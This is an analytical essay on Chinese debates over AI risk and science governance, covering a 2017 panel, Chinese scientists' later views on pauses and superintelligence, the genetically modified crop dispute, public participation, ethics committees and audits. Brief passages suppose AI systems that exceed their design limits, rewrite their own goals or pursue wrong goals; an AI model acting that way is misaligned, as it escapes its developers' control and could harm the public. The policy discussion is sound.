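The two scientists on the panel agreed about nearly everything else, but Wei would stop research at the point that Lin saw as one of its great goals. If each researcher sets a personal limit, the least cautious one determines how far the field goes, so Wei's restraint would achieve little while Lin's colleagues continued. A profession could adopt a common rule, but it would first have to settle this disagreement and then enforce the rule. By proposing legislation, Wei had in effect accepted that self-regulation was not enough.

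Wei's model, human cloning, also weakens Lin's argument that others would develop AI anyway. Scientists could have said the same of cloning, yet many countries prohibit it. But a ban on AI research would be much harder to keep, because AI may bring a country military and economic advantages that a cloned child does not.

Consciousness is a poor choice of limit in any case. Lin said that science had no adequate theory of how the brain processes information, and Wei told a member of the audience that consciousness was one of four great unsolved questions in science. A researcher who does not know how consciousness arises cannot tell when a program is about to become conscious. Consciousness may also be the wrong thing to look for, since a sufficiently capable machine with the wrong goal could do great damage without having feelings.

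### Who knows enough to judge

Lin thought that philosophy had less to contribute as science advanced, because philosophy was speculation, and once scientists could test a question by experiment, people had to accept the result. Jiang disagreed, saying that Stephen Hawking had returned many questions to the philosophers in *The Grand Design*. The book is poor support for Jiang's point, because it declares on its first page that philosophy is dead. But Lin's principle does not settle the matter either, because no experiment can show whether people should build a conscious machine.

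Zhu Songchun, a leading computer vision researcher then at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a sharper complaint later in 2017. Zhu said that people kept bringing out a physicist (evidently Hawking) who had worked on black holes in the 1970s and had never studied AI to predict the end of humanity. Zhu thought that most people who wrote about AI did not understand it, and that their errors grew with each retelling until they frightened themselves. As an example, Zhu cited a radio programme about two Facebook computers that had supposedly invented their own language, until a terrified programmer saved humanity by pulling the plug.

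The complaint is fair against invented stories, and it applies to Jiang, who illustrated some of his warnings with films. But the same essay also gives a reason to doubt the specialists. Zhu divided AI into six fields, including vision, language and robotics, and said that most professors knew only one of them, or even a single problem within one. If so, a specialist's knowledge of face recognition is not much help in judging where AI as a whole is going. Zhu thought that AI's main weakness was its lack of common sense, and that the prevailing method of training systems on large amounts of data would not overcome it. Later language models were built using that method, and they have gone much further than Zhu's argument would suggest.

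Zhu later moved to Peking University and has remained suspicious of alarming stories, though his complaint in January 2025 was about a story of American power. He told an interviewer that the United States strengthened its lead by persuading other countries that they could not compete without huge amounts of data and computing (Yuan, 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*). His remedy included more popularisation of science, the one-way communication that Jiang's circle had criticised. Zhu also wants AI that finds its own tasks and makes decisions from its own values, and he has designed a test meant to help make such systems safe. Jiang would probably still see developing them as nurturing a future danger.

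### Chinese AI scientists since 2023

Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has taken a position much closer to Jiang's. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Zeng told *Wenhui Bao* that companies were all building large models but few said how they would prevent the risks. He thought six months would be too short to solve the problem but better than no preparation.

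In the same interview, Zeng said that existing AI only looked intelligent and did not really understand anything. He agreed with Wei about how limited the machines were, but concluded that people should use the time to prepare. Their professional interests may also differ, because Zeng heads centres for AI ethics and safety, and public concern about risk makes the centres' work more important.

Zeng has since extended the warning to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he said it was better to "slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster, and that AI must not become an arms race. He also thought countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development, whereas Lin had treated a country's position in the race as a reason to continue. At a panel in April 2026, quoted in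 MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Zeng said nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI and collected statements that support its case, so the list is not evidence of how common Zeng's view is.

Some of China's most eminent computer scientists share Jiang's worry about AI. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, said in July 2025 that AI with general abilities was arriving faster than expected. He added that it lacked the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms, as Jin (2025) reported in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. That October, Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, signed an international statement against developing superintelligence, according to Asia Business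 Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. They were asking for something close to Jiang's proposal of stopping at the source, but only for superintelligence. In March 2017, Zhang had been on a panel at the Boao Forum for Asia. The forum's summary of the session said that AI replacing humans existed only in science fiction films.

Others want stronger safety measures without a slowdown. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 letter too, but said in 2025 that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that AI's safety and ability should advance at the same rate. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits Zhou's laboratory with some of China's best safety research, but finds that Huang's academy has produced little safety research.

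In their most recent statements, senior advisers favour continuing AI development. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, they responded to essays in which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests.

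Gong used Jiang's kind of suspicion to argue against slowing down. Asking what the leaders of American companies gain from a slowdown is reasonable, but leaving the pace to the market does not remove vested interests from the decision, because market forces consist largely of the interests of companies and their investors. Gong also called for mandatory incident reporting and compared AI to civil aviation, where companies innovate under strict safety rules. On that point he is closer to Jiang than to researchers who would regulate themselves.

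Lin had predicted in 2017 that American scientists would race ahead if China stopped. In 2026 the heads of two leading American companies were asking for restraint, though their companies had not stopped, and Chinese advisers were refusing it. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that China's foreign ministry had dismissed earlier proposals as fearmongering to protect American supremacy. Chinese experts rarely contradict official policy in public, so Gao's statement may not reflect what he or his colleagues privately think.

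Gao did accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This is a better limit than Wei's, because researchers can test what a system does more easily than whether it is conscious. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. If so, a company that intends to stop at Gao's limit could still pass it by accident.

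## Who should decide instead

If a company can cross its own safety limits without noticing, somebody outside the company has to help set and check those limits. Jiang says little about who that should be. In 文汇讲堂's record of the 2017 debate, he discussed which technologies a country should pursue and directed his most practical advice at local governments, but he did not set out a role for the public or for humanities scholars. Yu Hai came closer in his closing remarks, saying that AI could not advance as a matter for science alone and that society should restrain it through its existing culture, politics and methods of consultation.

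There is clearer evidence that Jiang's colleagues supported public participation than that Jiang did. Wu argued for it in 2003, and the editors who introduced his 2016 essay wrote that society as a whole must assess the results of research, because their unknown consequences can affect everyone. Others developed the argument, though Jiang belonged to the same circle and the view fits his suspicion of scientific authority.

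### Stopping at the source

Jiang's own proposal, to stop some technologies at the source, is about what to decide rather than who should decide. Stopping a technology early is easier because nobody depends on it yet. Once it exists, companies that have invested in it, workers who have trained for it and armies that have planned around it all have reasons to keep it.

Jiang wants to stop only some technologies, so he needs a way to choose them. The four classes in his book *今天让科学做什么* might provide one, but in the debate he named only two, contested work that is unnecessary and contested work that is unavoidable. If he sorted all work by whether it is contested and whether it is necessary, the other two classes would be uncontested work that is necessary and uncontested work that is not, but this is a guess based on the two he named.

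Jiang called for stopping at the source, which suits contested work that nobody needs, but shortly afterwards he classed AI as unavoidable. The two positions conflict less if AI is necessary only while other countries pursue it, because it could then be stopped once they agreed to give it up. But by that time hospitals and factories would rely on AI and thousands of people would know how to build it, so it would be too late to stop it at the source.

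Jiang's remarks make more sense if AI is divided by its uses. His example of unavoidable work was military AI. He treated industrial robots differently, and thought they were worth considering if they upgraded production technology. He objected to official encouragement for robots that merely cut costs, which is much milder than a ban, since a factory could still buy them with its own money. But this division fails for today's most capable systems, because a single general-purpose model can write factory software and help plan a military operation. A government can restrict one of these uses, but it cannot stop the underlying technology from developing while it funds the other.

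Somebody also has to decide which class a technology belongs to. Engineers can judge whether a robot makes a better product, but they have no special authority on whether the savings justify the lost jobs. The workers have a stronger claim to be heard on that question. If AI researchers alone decided which AI research was unavoidable, Jiang's scheme would hardly limit them.

### The dispute over genetically modified food

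People in China have already argued publicly, and at length, over who should make decisions about genetically modified (GM) crops. The crops had been controversial for a decade by October 2014, when the agriculture official made the remark about "Auntie Wang next door".

Chen Zhangliang, a vice-chair of the China Association for Science and Technology who had worked on GM plants, defended the scientists. In *科学家应加强与公众在转基因问题上的交流* (on why scientists should talk more with the public about GM crops), Chen (2015) granted that genetic modification could create harmful things, just as nuclear physics can produce bombs. But he said that scientists have a conscience, and that none had yet used the technique to endanger food. He explained that the insect-killing protein in GM cotton comes from a bacterium and that the human gut digests it. He said that more than 70 per cent of Chinese people had doubts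 about GM products, and he thought better communication would largely solve the problem.

Chen's explanation of the protein is a better argument than his appeal to conscience, because other people can check it. A conscientious scientist can still overlook a risk. Chen remembered being nervous in an early American test field of GM tomatoes, where he had to wear gloves and shoe covers and burn them after work. The animal tests and the review by several US agencies that followed gave people grounds for confidence.

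Zhu Xiaomin replied to the official by separating three decisions. Specialists judge whether a food is safe, the government decides whether to allow it, and shoppers decide whether to buy it. Zhu argued that the government's decision gets its legitimacy from the public, and asked who would really have made the final decision if experts approved a GM food and all the Auntie Wangs refused to buy it.

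Chen accepted part of this. He wanted GM products labeled out of respect for the public's right to know. Labels let shoppers decide for themselves but give them no part in the government's decision. They are a reasonable compromise for food, because someone who distrusts GM food can eat something else. Labels would do little about the harms Jiang fears from AI, because a person who refuses to use AI can still lose a job to it, and nobody could opt out of a catastrophe. The case for a public voice in government policy is therefore stronger for AI than for GM food.

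### How scientists lost control of the debate

The fullest account of the dispute is by Jia Hepeng, a science journalist who became a professor of communication. He had advised a university that developed GM rice on communicating with the public, so he is not a detached observer, but he is hard on the scientists. He writes in *Science in Movements* that they set out to persuade China's leaders and largely ignored everyone else. One senior biotechnologist recalled that colleagues at a meeting had sneered at someone who tried to convince the public that the crops were harmless. The scientists were also contemptuous of social scientists, some of whom later joined the opposition.

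The strategy began to fail in December 2004. Greenpeace had offered a story to *Southern Weekend*, a liberal newspaper. The reporter knew nothing about GM crops, but was attracted by the idea that highly respected scientists might be putting their own profit before the public interest. His article accused them of pushing for commercial GM rice for selfish reasons, and websites reposted it nearly 10,000 times within days. Jia credits the article with effectively halting the rice's progress to market. Suspicion of researchers' interests, which Jiang would later apply to AI, had thus already helped to block one technology in China.

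China's government granted biosafety certificates to GM rice in 2009, and protests spread across the country when the news came out. More than 120 scholars tried to petition the national legislature in March 2010. Maoist websites attacked the crops as an American plot. From 2013 the television presenter Cui Yongyuan led the campaign, and six of his posts from the winter of 2018–19 drew about 143 million views. Sixty-one members of China's national academies of science and engineering petitioned the leadership in 2013 to speed up GM rice, but the petition changed nothing. At the end of 2020 China had still not given final approval to a new GM crop. It began to license GM maize and soya for commercial planting three years later.

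Jia sorted articles on GM crops from four Chinese newspapers, published between 1995 and 2016, by their attitude. His figures add up to 324 favourable articles, 178 neutral ones and 62 hostile ones, so a hostile press does not fully explain this defeat. But most of the favourable articles appeared in official and scientific papers, while *Southern Weekend* printed 17 hostile articles and 9 favourable ones. Of the 256 articles about scientific progress, 208 were favourable, but among the 159 about regulation and public accountability, hostile articles slightly outnumbered favourable ones. People who wanted to know whether they could trust the scientists and regulators could not learn that from good news about the science.

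They had some reason to doubt. In 2012 it emerged that researchers led by a Tufts University professor had fed Chinese children "golden rice", a GM variety, without properly informed consent. The experiment did not show that the rice was harmful, but it seriously breached research ethics, and it shows why a parent might not accept a scientist's assurance about the profession's conscience.

Jiang's part in the dispute is unclear. Jia lists an "X. Jiang", writing in 2014, among the Chinese scholars who called for more public participation in GM policy. This may well be Jiang Xiaoyuan, but many Chinese scholars share the surname and initial. Even if it is him, calling for participation would not make him an opponent of the crops.

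The public never had a formal say over GM rice. It had influence because the leaders feared unrest, so it could delay a decision but could not examine the evidence or propose conditions. A proper role might have led to a better debate or to the same refusal, and the Chinese case is not enough to tell which.

### Does the public know enough?

Opponents of public participation can also cite the GM dispute. In 2010 and 2011, journalists campaigning against the crops reported that sows had miscarried and mice had disappeared after eating GM maize. The story was false, but it caused a panic. A national survey in 2016 found that 40 per cent of Chinese people believed GM crops were an American conspiracy against China. A public that believes such things could easily block a safe technology, or approve a dangerous one if a popular presenter recommended it.

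The usual remedy is to teach the public more science. Chen Peng and Zhang Lin (2016), of the newspaper *China Science Daily*, recalled that some people considered 2014 the year GM popularisation was completely defeated. They blamed the closed circles in which scientists, officials and the media worked. Jia Hepeng and Fan Jingqun (2015) reviewed nearly 400 papers from around the world in *转基因何以持续争议* (on why the GM controversy persists) and similarly found that scientists who explained GM crops to the public neglected what the public was worried about. Zhu gives the example of the agriculture ministry's kindergarten, whose website said it cooked with non-GM oil. Parents wanted to know why a ministry that kept approving GM crops did not feed them to its own children, which a lesson in genetics would not have explained.

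Ignorance is still a problem when decisions depend on technical facts. Juries offer a partial answer, since jurors need no training in forensic science but hear experts from both sides. A similar panel on AI could learn a good deal in several weeks, but it would work only if the experts disagreed openly in front of it. Experts do disagree, so anyone who leaves the decision to them must still choose which ones. For example, Xiao Xianjing and Lu Qunfeng reported that at a 2010 forum on the risks of GM crops, a botanist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that the crops could cause new pests and "superweeds".

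Public decisions also take time and money. In *转基因技术的伦理问题* (on the ethics of GM technology), Yang Tongjin (2010), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, accepts that democratic decisions may cost more than expert ones but says people in a risky society have to accept this. His argument is persuasive for decisions about whether to allow a whole technology, but it would be a poor reason to convene citizens for every experiment.

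### Distrust of experts

A more political worry is that criticism like Jiang's encourages people to reject expertise altogether. Wang Shuo (2024), a researcher at Tsinghua University, examines this danger in *当代西方社会的科学平民主义* (on science-related populism in Western society). Science-related populists think that an immoral scientific elite has taken from ordinary, decent people the power to decide what scientists study and what counts as knowledge. Researchers in Zurich measure this attitude with eight statements, including that scientists are only after their own advantage and that people should rely more on common sense and less on scientific studies.

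The first of these statements sounds like the interest premise, but Jiang's argument depends only on the weaker claim that researchers' interests affect their judgement, and it does not give common sense authority over scientific results. People may lose sight of this difference in a heated campaign. *Southern Weekend*'s accusation was about particular scientists and their profits, but within a few years many people believed the whole technology was a foreign plot.

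Wang sees signs of this populism in China, mainly in distrust of experts. In national surveys, the share of people dissatisfied with experts and scholars rose from 9.9 per cent in 2013 to 20.3 per cent in 2017. Nearly 800 topics about experts reached the trending list of the social network Weibo between 2020 and 2022, many about everyday advice, such as eating only until 70 per cent full at dinner. Wang doubts whether the Western concept fits, because he thinks Chinese critics mostly attack individual experts, often over economics and health, whereas Western critics attack science itself. In one survey during the pandemic, people with more education and income trusted experts less, which suggests that ignorance is not the main cause of the distrust in China.

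Wang wants policymakers to listen to the public without weakening scientists' professional judgement. He also praises a 2023 code of conduct under which members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences should not publish academic opinions outside their own fields. Applied consistently, such a rule would restrain AI researchers as well as their critics. For example, a machine learning specialist who assures the public that new jobs will replace the old ones is making a claim about economics, which is outside their field.

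### Science fiction as a source

Jiang came to AI through science fiction, and some of his warnings rely on films. Xu Yingjin (2022), a philosopher at Fudan University, argues in *阐释的偏差* (on how science fiction films misread AI) that such films systematically mislead the public. Xu does not discuss Jiang, but the criticism bears on Jiang's method. Because an algorithm makes a poor film character, film-makers give AI a human body, knowledge of everything, and an easy command of language and feeling. Xu thinks this also has effects outside the cinema. In 2017, for example, Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with a human face that was little more than a chatbot with speech software.

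Xu is right about the bodies, but Jiang did not make this mistake in 2015, when he worried about an AI without a body that spread through the internet. Xu also cited the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with a program, as an example of conversation far beyond what the technology could do. Within months of his article, chatbots that talk fluently about almost anything reached the public, and some users have become attached to them. In this respect the film was a better guide than Xu's technical assessment. One success does not make films reliable, however, and Jiang would need other evidence to show that any particular disaster is likely.

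Xu also observes that science fiction has won AI commercial and official support, and that it creates false hopes as well as false fears. Researchers have therefore benefited from the same films that frighten the public. Xu would like film-makers to learn from the AI industry and people from the industry to help write the films. This would probably make the films more accurate, but from Jiang's point of view it would also let an interested party shape how the public imagines its products.

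### Who would choose the participants?

The whole public cannot attend a meeting, so someone has to choose who represents it. In *Laypeople in Elites' Chamber*, Xu Ling and Cai Zhong of Nanjing University propose gradually bringing ordinary people into the Xiangshan Science Conference, an elite Chinese forum. Laypeople could then hear the arguments before scientists in a field have settled on their plans. But a few lay guests among specialists may be too polite or intimidated to object, and the conference does not decide what the government funds.

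Chinese proposals differ in how much power they would give the public. In *科技伦理治理中的公众参与* (on public participation in governing the ethics of science and technology), Wang Jichao and Zhai Xiaomei (2025) see the public as an active party that can advise on policy and supervise research, and say that the public should support the expansion of knowledge. Liu Li and Lu Xiaocheng, of Tsinghua University, are more cautious in *科技政策制定中的公众和谐参与模式研究* (on harmonious public participation in science policy). They want participation to be orderly and harmonious, and hope it will produce a more rational public. This kind of participation could improve a policy's details, but it would be less useful to people who think the policy should not exist, because their objection would conflict with the requirement of harmony.

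The government's role is the hardest problem in applying Jiang's argument in China. Officials could choose participants who have no stake in AI research but depend on the state, which has its own interest in winning the race with other countries. Choosing participants by lot would make it harder for officials to pick agreeable people, but they would still write the question and invite the witnesses. The GM dispute suggests how much disagreement they might tolerate. Jia reports that courts heard two lawsuits over secrecy against the agriculture ministry, which won both, and that the propaganda authorities began to interfere with reporting on GM crops after 2015.

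To influence decisions, participants would need access to the evidence, the right to publish their conclusions and a guarantee that the government would respond to them. A veto would give them more power, but it would also let a badly informed panel block useful research. A power to delay a project until its developers had answered specific objections would be a reasonable compromise, but it would work only if the developers had to stop in the meantime.

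### Ethics committees and outside audits

China already requires some researchers to have their work reviewed by others. Under its trial measures for the ethical review of science and technology, in force since December 2023, universities, research institutes and companies must set up a review committee if they do ethically sensitive work in fields such as medicine and AI. Each committee has at least seven members, including scientific peers and specialists in subjects such as ethics and law, and some members must come from outside the institution. The committee can refuse a project. For certain high-risk work, including highly autonomous decision systems used where safety is at stake, the authorities also arrange a second review by other experts. In August 2025 the industry ministry published a draft version for AI, which kept the committees inside the institutions.

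These committees meet Jiang's demand that researchers not be the only judges, and they give ethicists a formal vote. But the institution that wants to do the research sets up the committee. A university that wants a grant, or a company that wants a product, can choose members who rarely object. The rules also do not reserve a seat for ordinary citizens. And a committee that examines one project at a time cannot easily judge whether a whole line of research should continue, because each project may look harmless by itself.

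Illinois was the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An independent auditor can find weaknesses that a company has overlooked or does not want to disclose, so the law addresses the worry about interests more directly than an internal committee does. The auditor's independence will depend partly on who chooses and pays for the audit, because a firm that hopes to be hired again has an interest in keeping its client satisfied.

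Auditors are also experts, and the public has no more part in an audit than in a company's internal tests. Auditors can establish whether a developer manages its risks competently, but the developer and the legislature still decide which risks are worth taking. Voters in Illinois can at least replace their legislators if they dislike the result. Chinese citizens have no comparable way to remove the officials who supervise the ethics committees, so a seat on the committees would matter more to them.
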